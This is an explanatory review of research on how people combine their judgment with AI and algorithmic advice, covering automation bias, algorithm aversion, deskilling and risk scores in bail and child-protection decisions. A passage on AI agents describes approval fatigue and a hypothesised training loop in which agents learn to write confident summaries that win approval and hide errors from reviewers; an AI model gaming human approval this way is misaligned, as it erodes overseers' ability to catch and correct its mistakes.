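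Double counting seems to have done little damage here. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and people gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of the weight they should have. In a simulation, giving GPT-4o's answers the proper weight raised accuracy to 87.7%, closing most of the gap. The data also ruled out the possibility that people ignored the overlap entirely, but couldn't establish how far they corrected for it. Overlap was higher in mathematics (20%) than in physics (4%), and it could be much higher for a radiologist and an AI looking at the same scan.

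Another experiment casts doubt on the idea that people multiply odds at all. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then said "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. Across 60,252 pairs of answers, people changed their answers most when the AI contradicted a confident belief. If they had been multiplying the odds by a fixed amount, they would have changed their answers most when they were unsure.

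Participants who already put the chance of "over 21" above about 62% hardly changed their estimates on average when the AI agreed with them. Correlation neglect would have made them more confident. But the AI gave no probability, and people may respond differently to a precise figure such as 89%. Kovach and colleagues found large differences between individuals, and fewer than half clearly stopped updating in this way. The patterns in Amin and colleagues' model are therefore better treated as a warning about high overlap than as a forecast for any particular hospital.

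### The no-free-lunch theorem

Even people who reason flawlessly about their own evidence can go wrong when they don't know how the AI's mistakes relate to theirs. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) proved this for yes-or-no decisions in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They assume that the person and the AI both give calibrated probabilities, meaning that when either one gives a probability of 70%, the answer is yes 70% of the time. They ask which fixed rules for combining the two probabilities are guaranteed to be at least as accurate as the *less* accurate of the two.

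The only such rules are those that always follow the same one of the two, except when the other is completely certain. Averaging the probabilities fails, and so does following whoever is more confident. The table shows how averaging can go wrong in a clinic with nine patients.

| Patients | Condition | Doctor's probability | AI's probability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ill | 67% | 25% | 46% |
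| 1 | Healthy | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| 6 | Healthy | 0% | 25% | 13% |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. Two of the three patients the doctor gives a 67% chance of being ill are ill, as are two of the eight the AI gives a 25% chance. If a probability above 50% counts as a diagnosis of illness, the doctor classifies eight of the nine patients correctly and the AI seven. The average of their probabilities never reaches 50%, so anyone using it would miss both ill patients and classify seven correctly.

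If we add a second clinic where the doctor and the AI swap places, each is right for 15 of the 18 patients overall, while the average is right for only 14.

A different rule, which diagnoses illness whenever one probability is 67% and the other is 25%, would get all 18 patients right. But in other clinics, the patients with that pair of probabilities are healthy and the doctor and the AI are both still calibrated, so the rule fails. The full proof by Peng and colleagues works the same way. Wherever a rule departs from one party's judgment, they construct a set of cases in which the departure is a mistake, then combine these sets until the rule does worse than every party.

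Certainty is an exception, because no further evidence can change a calibrated probability of 0 or 1. The one safe form of collaboration is therefore for one party to make the decisions and the other to step in only when certain that a decision is wrong. Being 95% confident isn't enough, because the 5% of cases in which the second party is mistaken may be the ones in which the two disagree.

The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed, so it doesn't show that averaging usually fails. It also applies only to fixed rules scored on right and wrong answers. Under squared error, the average of two probabilities is never worse than the less accurate of the two. Nor does the theorem apply when the errors are known to be independent, or when there are enough past cases with known outcomes to learn which party to trust where. Courts and hospitals could collect records of such cases, although outcomes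 are often missing for cases decided one way.

Partial delegation, where a system assigns each case to a person or an AI, requires the same knowledge. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proved that the system must be able to tell where each is better. The system can't do this perfectly when the person relies on information it can't observe, and that information is often why the person was worth consulting.

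### Advice that is guaranteed to help

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider someone with partial knowledge of an AI's quality. For example, a scientist can easily compare an AI's predictions with their own for hundreds of possible experiments, but can't find out how accurate the AI is without running them. Byun and Wilder look for a way to use the AI that improves on the scientist's own forecast for every level of AI quality the scientist considers possible.

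The method adds a small fraction of the AI's "surprise", the part of its prediction that can't be predicted from the scientist's forecast, to that forecast. This is guaranteed to reduce squared error if the AI's predictions have at least some minimum positive relationship with the truth and its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as the scientist's. If they do, a scientist who has guessed too high may see an even higher prediction from the AI and move further from the truth.

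If the errors do tend to go together, a guarantee of this kind is possible only when:

γ < δ × (share of the variance in the person's forecasts that is error)

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth. If δ is 0.5, γ must be below 0.2 when error makes up 40% of the variance in the person's forecasts, and below 0.05 when it makes up 10%. The more accurate the person's forecasts, the harder it is to be sure that the AI will help. Byun and Wilder show that the same condition is enough for yes-or-no investment decisions, if the person overrules their own judgment only when even a pessimistic reading of the AI's prediction supports doing so.

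People's errors had a correlation of 0.96 with those of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. The correlation was 0.22 for predictions about the results of 43 social science experiments. The ForecastBench correlation may be misleading, because people and GPT-5 both had squared errors above 0.45, while answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would give 0.25. Still, both correlations were positive, which is the difficult case.

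Byun and Wilder also tried changing the instructions to GPT-5, for example by asking it to correct likely human errors or to argue against the obvious answer. Only asking for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments made the correlation negative. This raised GPT-5's own squared error from 0.029 to 0.035, but combining its new predictions with the human forecasts cut the error by about 6%, compared with 3% for its original, more accurate predictions.

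## When do people follow wrong advice or reject right advice?

Pilots worked with automated advisers long before most doctors or judges did, so much of the early research on misplaced trust comes from aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people flying a simple simulator with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, gives fuller figures.

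Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever they passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge went into the red, which happened 100 times over eight short flights. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew the aid could make mistakes and that the map and gauges were always right.

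The aid failed to announce six of the events, and for six others it gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted. Missing a problem because the automation didn't flag it is an error of omission. Following a wrong instruction, without checking it or despite contrary evidence, is an error of commission. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

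Students relied on the aid too much, but not because they overestimated its accuracy. It announced 94% of events, while students guessed that it had announced about 81%. They underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount.

Aviation Today (2000) treated the results as a warning about cockpit automation. But students with the aid did better overall, as the average numbers of correct responses show. (Skitka doesn't report the unaided figure for the third row, but her totals imply it.)

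| Events | Without the aid | With the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct announcement | 71.9 | 83.0 | +11.2 |
| 6 with no announcement | 5.8 | 3.6 | −2.3 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | About 6 | 2.1 | −3.9 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 | +5.0 |

The aid's mistakes therefore cancelled out more than half of the benefit from its correct announcements. At these rates, it would have stopped helping once it was wrong about one event in five, though students might have been warier of an aid that erred that often. The total also counts every event equally. If the unannounced events had been engine fires and the rest routine radio calls, the aid would have done more harm than good.

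In another experiment, Skitka had 48 students fly alone and 48 pairs fly together, with the co-pilot doing multiplication problems as well as watching the instruments. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students flying alone. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no difference either. Training affected how many wrong instructions people followed, but not how many unannounced events they missed.

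Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on it. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. When pilots described their decisions afterwards, they often "remembered" seeing cues that would have fitted the situation but had not been there.

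### Where attention goes

In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained such errors by how people divide their attention. Someone doing several tasks at once has to neglect one, and the task a reliable machine is already doing looks like the safest to neglect. Usually nothing goes wrong, so checking even less next time seems safe. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that this happens to experts as well as novices, and that practice and instructions do not reliably prevent it.

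More accurate software makes people more likely to accept its advice when it is wrong. A radiologist who reviews 200 scans a day will see two software errors a day if the software is wrong 1% of the time, but only one a week if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. With other patients waiting, the radiologist has less reason to check each scan carefully when almost every check finds no error.

People can make errors of commission by skipping the check, or by looking at the contrary evidence and then discounting it or failing to take it in. The pilots' false memories suggest that some of them did the latter. A hospital can deal with skipped checks by making doctors examine the evidence before they see the advice, but this won't help if the doctors discount what they find.

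### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People also reject good advice. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to make forecasts, such as predicting how well business students would do from their applications. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or on a statistical model's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts chose it less often than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it do better than a person. Participants who watched the model saw it make mistakes, and they lost confidence in it faster than in people who made mistakes.

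*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that the same numerical estimate influenced people more when they were told it came from an algorithm than when they were told it came from other people. The estimates included a stranger's weight, judged from a photograph.

Researchers measure this influence by the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance that someone moves from their first estimate towards the advice:

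weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first guesses 60 kg, is advised 80 kg and settles on 69 kg, they have moved 9 of the 20 kg towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.45. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic advice received about this weight on average in Logg's research, compared with a typical weight of about 0.3 for advice in general.

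The two findings are compatible because the experiments asked people to choose between different things. Dietvorst's participants chose between an algorithm they had seen make mistakes and human judgment, often their own. Logg's participants mostly hadn't seen the algorithm fail, and the alternative was another person's judgment. Their preference for the algorithm weakened when they had to choose between its estimate and their own. Professional forecasters also gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

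People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than another person's (algorithm appreciation) and still rely on it too little. If the adviser and the person are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best weight on the advice is 50%. If the adviser is an algorithm whose expected squared error is half the person's, the best weight rises to about 67%. A person who moves 45% of the way towards such an algorithm's advice is giving it too little weight, even though they would give another person's advice less.

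*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a 2026 review, describes doctors who dismiss correct AI suggestions that contradict their first impression and accept wrong ones that fit it. A doctor whose general attitude to AI stays the same can therefore rely on it too little for one patient's scan and too much for the next.

### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

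In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's answers to an exercise, along with a recommended mark of 5 out of 10, and asked what mark the answers deserved. They told some teachers that a colleague had recommended the 5 and others that an AI grading system had.

The recommended mark was always wrong. The fair mark was 8 in one version, where four of the student's five answers were correct, and 2 in the other, where only one was. Teachers had a list of which answers were correct, so they didn't need to work that out from the subject matter.

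When the recommended mark, a 5, was too harsh, teachers' own marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had recommended it and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%. When the recommended mark was too generous, teachers' average error was 1.93 points with the colleague label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

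This second result is imprecise. The interval for generous marks runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. The difference between the two cases was significant in an analysis of all the teachers together, which is better evidence that the direction of the error matters.

The label also matters less than the recommendation itself. The harsh mark was three points too low, and teachers left nearly half of that error uncorrected on average, even when they thought the mark came from a colleague. When it was labelled as coming from AI, they left about another tenth of the error uncorrected. Psychologists call the tendency of a first number to pull later judgments towards itself anchoring.

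It is less clear why the AI label had an effect. Goulas and colleagues estimate that teachers' views of the grader's ability account for 73% of the effect, because a harsh AI seemed competent. But teachers gave those views after marking the work, so they may have been justifying their marks. Teachers also rated the AI's ability below the colleague's on average in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the label made the grader seem more competent.

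The effect was largest among teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or were confident with technology. These differences are uncertain, but the experiment provides no evidence that being comfortable with technology makes people better at checking it.

### Pathologists with an unreliable AI

Rosbach and colleagues tested a working AI that made its own mistakes. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. The experts judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with the AI's estimates. For half the images in each round, they had a ten-second countdown.

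The researchers had trained the AI on one set of breast cancer images and also used it on other sets, including images of bowel cancer. About half of its results were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors. The experts' average error still fell when they used the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown.

One common genetic test depends on whether tumour cells make up at least 25% of the sample, so the researchers also counted how often experts' estimates fell on the correct side of that threshold. Of the 560 estimates made with the AI, 29 (5%) moved from the wrong side to the correct side in line with the AI, and 38 (7%) moved from the correct side to the wrong side in line with it.

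The AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average, but slightly more of the changes across the 25% line were harmful (38) than helpful (29). That difference could easily be due to chance. Still, it shows how a hospital's average error could fall without the hospital getting any better at deciding which samples to test. Improving an estimate from 80% to 70% reduces the average error but doesn't affect the decision, because both are above the 25% line. If an estimate slips from 27% to 23%, the decision changes even though the average error barely does.

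The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The chance that a wrong AI misleads an expert who was right must therefore be higher. In the flight simulator, students followed two-thirds of the wrong instructions, but a similar calculation puts commission errors at only 4% of events. The AI may not have caused all 38 reversals, however. Experts' estimates vary from one occasion to the next, and no group judged the images twice without the AI to show how many estimates would have reversed anyway.

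Time pressure did not make these reversals more common; there were 19 in each condition. When they happened, the experts' estimates were further from the truth under the countdown (off by 27.8 points, against 19.4 without it). Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, but with so few cases and a large spread in both conditions, the difference could be chance. The evidence is stronger that experts moved further towards the AI's estimate when hurried, about 54% of the way instead of 48%. A ten-second countdown is also a poor imitation of time pressure in a hospital, which usually comes from a long list of cases.

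More experienced experts gave the AI's advice less weight. That makes them more accurate when the AI is wrong but less accurate when it is right, so it doesn't show that they were better at telling right advice from wrong.

### Doctors with a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) examined whether doctors notice when an AI stops working. The 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper describes all the participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors.

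Participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but the researchers set its recommendations to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. They also paired each sound in the last ten with the picture from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The others listened and answered first, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's. Answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think a case through before they can rely on advice. If automation bias comes from people skipping checks, cognitive forcing should reduce it.

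Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help. Across both groups, accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last ten. In those last ten, people who judged first were right 52% of the time, which is about chance, and people who saw the AI's answer first were right 65% of the time. The 13-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is only weak evidence that judging first lowers accuracy.

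The accuracy of the judge-first group's initial answers did not fall significantly as the AI got worse, so these participants could still do the task. They listened to the recording, often answered correctly and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. Inattention may explain why students missed unannounced events in the simulator, but it can't fully explain why people gave up a right answer they had just worked out.

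The researchers suspect that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the judge-first group, confidence in their own initial answers had fallen significantly by the third set of ten cases, while trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

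Some of this deference was reasonable. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time alone and believes the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, the two will disagree on about 32% of recordings, and the AI will be right in 91% of those disagreements. It is therefore sensible for the doctor to switch to the AI's answer in any single disagreement.

The total number of disagreements should have been reason to suspect the AI. The same doctor would disagree with an AI that is always wrong on about seven recordings in ten. If the AI were 96% accurate, seven or more disagreements in ten recordings would happen only about 1.4% of the time. But a doctor would notice this only by keeping count, and each disagreement taken alone looks like the doctor's own mistake. A hospital's computers could easily keep that count across all its doctors.

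The published procedure also doesn't mention feedback after each case, and Berger and colleagues think such feedback helps people learn when to trust an AI. Real failures may be harder to spot in one respect, because few systems fall from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases. But in practice doctors would also have the patient and other test results to compare with the AI's answer.

### Do reviewers stay able to catch errors?

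All of these experiments lasted one or two sessions, but an institution that makes a person check an AI relies on them to do it for years. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument that this is harder than it sounds. She was writing about industrial plants, where designers automated the routine work and left operators to watch the system and take over when something went wrong.

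People are bad at watching for events that rarely happen. They also lose skills they don't use, so an operator who no longer runs the plant by hand gets worse at it. Yet the operator has to take over in the situations the automation couldn't handle, which tend to be the hardest. Bainbridge therefore concluded that operators may matter more as control systems become more advanced. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) apply the point about watching for rare events to hospitals, and argue that hospitals should not depend on clinicians' watchfulness to make AI safe.

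People may also choose to make less effort. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications with the help of AI systems of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse AI. This goes against the pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, where people gained more from AI that was better than they were. One experiment doesn't overturn that pattern, but it shows that the way people use better software can cancel out the improvement.

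The best-known evidence of fading skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible polyps on the screen, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4% of the time in the three months after.

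Critics pointed out that the study was observational, so the patients or working conditions may have changed at the same time. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had the AI. This suggests that lost skill was not the only cause, because AI normally helps with this task. Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs* cites an analysis of 43 clinical trials in which AI-assisted colonoscopies revealed more polyps than conventional ones. Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose their skill.

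Even if doctors do get worse at searching a screen that the AI hasn't marked, a hospital that always keeps the AI on could still benefit overall. But doctors need that same skill to notice growths the AI misses. Doctors who have lost some of it will make more errors of omission, and the hospital's records won't show these errors unless someone examines the patient again.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, such as editing files or making payments. The person in charge has to follow plans and actions that the agent produces faster than anyone can read them. Many agents also repeatedly ask for permission, and users end up approving the requests without paying attention, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents also weakens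 the knowledge and critical judgment people need to supervise them, and that newcomers may never acquire either.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, which means keeping track of a plan as it unfolds. This is a good reason to think agents are harder to supervise than search engines, but it doesn't show that people get worse at supervising them over time. The evidence they cite for a decline includes users' own reports and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Neither measures whether experienced supervisors catch fewer errors than they used to. Organisations could measure this by planting known errors in an agent's work, as Mitchell and colleagues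 suggest, and recording how many each reviewer finds each month.

Poor oversight could also make the agents worse. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign that a system has done well, and train later versions to earn more of it. If tired reviewers approve whatever has a short, confident summary, training will favour agents that write such summaries, whether or not the work is sound. Those summaries would make errors harder to catch even for an attentive reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not observed it from start to finish. It depends on developers treating an approval as proof that someone checked the work. They could avoid that mistake by comparing a sample of approvals with an independent review.

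## Do risk scores improve the decisions of judges and child-protection workers?

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can leave jail before trial and on what conditions. Many judges first see a pretrial risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new crime. Kentucky calculated its score with a very simple checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant had missed court before or had another case pending (Albright 2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*). Each answer could add points, and the total classified the defendant as low risk (0 to 5), moderate risk (6 to 13) or high risk (14 to 24). Officials set the points by fitting a statistical model to the state's past cases.

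A score only ranks defendants. To turn it into advice, someone has to pick the score at which the tool stops recommending release, so two counties that use the same scores but different cutoffs could give opposite advice about the same person.

### Selective labels

Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of those released (15%) fail, meaning they miss court or commit a crime. A tool would also have released 800, including 700 of the same people, 80 of whom fail. The judge keeps the other 100 in jail, so nobody knows how many of them would have failed. The tool's failure rate could be anywhere from 10% (80/800), if none of the 100 would have failed, to 22.5% (180/800), if all of them would have.

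This is the selective labels problem, where researchers see the outcome only for cases decided one way. The judge may have jailed the 100 defendants for a good reason that the score leaves out, so researchers can't assume they would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. To get around this, researchers need something to be assigned at random, such as who sees the advice or which judge gets the case.

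### One judge in Wisconsin

The Dane County trial randomized whether the judge saw advice from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment. The tool uses a defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to score the risks of missing court, of a new crime and of a new violent crime. A formula combines the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant leave without depositing money.

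Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as a false positive if the defendant would have committed no new crime on a signature bond. They can't observe this directly, but they can measure how the advice changed the number of false positives. Suppose 2,000 defendants are randomly split into two equal groups, and the judge sees the advice for only one. In the group with advice, 620 defendants get a signature bond and commit no new crime, compared with 600 in the other group. Because the split is random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. We don't need to know that number to conclude that the advice prevented about 20 unnecessary bail orders.

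The judge agreed with the tool more often when shown its recommendation. But in the 1,891 cases analysed so far, seeing the recommendation made no significant difference to false positives, false negatives or total errors.

The tool alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge, with no clear difference in releases followed by a new crime. The judge decides better than the tool if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the trial does not yet show which is better. That includes ratios below 1, which many people would choose because they think a new crime is worse than an unnecessary bail order. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and did not find the tool better at any of them.

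Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the Public Safety Assessment's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and its recommendations too were harsher than the judge's decisions. The best rule they found for using the assessment was to show the judge its advice only for defendants with several high scores, which would cut the error rate by about one percentage point.

These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present them to illustrate their method. The researchers also judge each decision only by what the defendant would have done if released on a signature bond. Cash bail therefore counts as correct for anyone who would have committed a crime, even if that person could have paid the bail and committed it anyway.

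### Sixty-two judges in one city

The best-known estimate in favour of algorithms comes from Kleinberg and colleagues. Albright reports their 2018 calculation that leaving bail decisions to an algorithm could cut jail populations by 42% with no change in crime rates.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared individual judges with the tool they used. The study covered 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the tool's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

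Judges there work rotating shifts, so defendants are assigned to them almost at random. The defendants of a judge who releases nearly everyone therefore show how nearly all defendants would behave if released. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or had a new arrest, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score to estimate how the tool would have done at any release rate. Without the random assignment, they could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the tool, depending on what the jailed defendants would have done.

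They then compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they simulated the tool's decisions by releasing the 80% with the lowest scores. This removed differences in strictness, so any difference in results had to come from how well the judge and the tool identified risky defendants.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who committed an offence or missed a court date by 2.4 percentage points, to about 16%. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and about 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though the second figure is imprecise (standard error 14 points). If the judges had followed the tool and kept their release rates the same, they would have prevented about 300 of these offences and missed court dates a year.

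If the city had released every defendant, the share of released defendants who got into trouble would have fallen from 15.9% to 14.7%. But the number who got into trouble would have risen from about 13 to about 15 in every 100 defendants, because more would have been free.

Judges who did worse on this measure may care about some kinds of misconduct more than others. But the results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only new crimes, counted only violent ones, or weighted each offence by its cost to society. They also built a more sophisticated algorithm, like the one in the 2018 study, but it lowered misconduct by only another 0.4 points. A simple points system could therefore achieve most of the improvement over the judges.

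### The judges who did better

The remaining 10% of judges, about six people, did better than the tool. This share has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could be close to zero or above 20%. But the differences between judges seem real, because those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half.

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others. They were similar in length of career, politics and demographics, although they were less likely to be former police officers. They also used the facts in the tool's checklist in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information that the tool left out.

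Weaker judges put too much weight on details that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address, and too little on warning signs in the file that predicted misconduct. After a case in which an unrelated defendant was accused of a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate also fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay.

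The better judges also set money bail less often and more often required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. Treatment might prevent misconduct, so some of these judges' advantage may come from helping defendants behave rather than from predicting who would.

A court could use these findings to decide whose overrides to allow, but it would need a lot of data. Even with nearly 38,000 cases, most estimates of individual judges' performance were too noisy to be reliable.

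### Why the two studies point in different directions

| | Dane County | Mid-Atlantic city |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 1 | 62 |
| Cases | 1,891 | 37,855 |
| Tool | Public Safety Assessment, used in many counties | Built for the city |
| Misconduct counted | New crime | New crime or missed court date |
| Strictness of the tool alone | Its own cut-off | Matched to each judge |
| Result for the tool alone | More unnecessary bail than the judge | Less misconduct than most judges |

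The cut-off may explain much of the difference. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail more often than the judge imposed it, and each unnecessary bail order counted as a mistake. In the city, the researchers removed differences in strictness before comparing judges with the tool. A tool can rank defendants by risk better than a judge does and still recommend more unnecessary bail if its cut-off is too strict.

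Dane County's results also come from a single judge, and if one judge in ten does better than the tool, that judge could be one of them. The city's judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, so they had less chance to learn things that weren't in the tool's data.

The studies also made different comparisons. The Dane County study compared the judge's decisions with and without the tool's advice, which is a test of augmentation, and found no clear gain. In the city study, every judge had the tool, so the study can't show whether the tool improved their decisions. It does show that most of the judges fell short of synergy, because they would have done better by following the tool's ranking. The city study is the stronger evidence on whether judges or the tool predict better. But a court that handed its decisions to a tool without adjusting the cut-off could still get the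 extra bail orders seen in Dane County.

### Changing the recommendation without changing the score

Kentucky's experience shows how much the cut-off for recommending release can matter even when a judge makes the final decision. Before June 2011, judges could hear a defendant's risk level over the phone, but it came with no recommendation. A new law then made release without money bail the recommendation for everyone at low or moderate risk, about 90% of cases, without changing how the scores were calculated. Judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants that way.

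Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. Release without money bail rose from 31% to about 46% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. After accounting for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself made release without money bail 30% to 40% more common for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off.

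Release also rose by about 15 points for people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. Judges could hardly have learned anything new about them from the score. Albright's explanation is that judges bear less of the blame for a release that goes wrong if it was recommended. Convenience may also have contributed, because judges who departed from the recommendation had to give a reason, though a few words were enough.

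US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains immigrants facing deportation, used software that could recommend release, detention or referral to a supervisor. On 5 June 2017, the agency removed release from the list. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) found that actual releases then fell by about half, from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

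The software now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, but officers became only slightly more likely to override it. When they ordered a release, supervisors overruled them more often than before. According to Hausman, officers had overridden well over half of the release recommendations before the change, but almost none of the detention recommendations. They were far more deferential than bail judges, perhaps because they answer to supervisors. The agency also changed how the software scored the risk of absconding, so the missing recommendation may not explain the whole fall.

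ICE's officers kept their formal authority over each case, but the agency halved releases by editing its software. Neither study tested whether decisions became more accurate. In both places, officials used a recommendation to change how many people were released, a policy choice that cannot be derived from a risk score.

### Child-protection workers with faulty scores

Workers who answer reports of child abuse or neglect have to decide quickly which families to investigate. In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave them a tool that uses government records to score each report from 1 to 20. At the highest levels of risk, the tool labels an investigation mandatory, though a worker can still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval. After the launch, a fault made the tool miscount some records and show the wrong score for some families.

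De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether workers could tell when the tool was wrong. They studied 11,802 reports from before and after the launch. Workers investigated 66% of all reports that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They resisted some of the faulty labels, but still investigated most of the families concerned. (Some of those investigations may have been right, because a lower correct score doesn't mean that a child was safe.)

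Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of the families whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families in the first group and 15% of those in the second.

Unlike the doctors who abandoned correct answers to follow a failing AI, these workers could look up the records behind a score. They had also learned to do the job without the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether people hired since its launch would do as well. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, so the study provides little evidence about what would happen if the tool failed badly.

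Among families whose correct score was high enough to require an investigation, workers investigated at about the same rate however low the displayed score was. They evidently relied on other information in these cases, which protects families from a faulty score but also limits the benefit of a correct one.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five workers discussed each report and decided together whether to investigate. The tool scored each child from 1 to 20 on the risk of entering foster care within two years, using the family's past records but not the new allegation. After hearing the allegation, the team could see the score for about half of households, chosen at random; the score was hidden for the rest.

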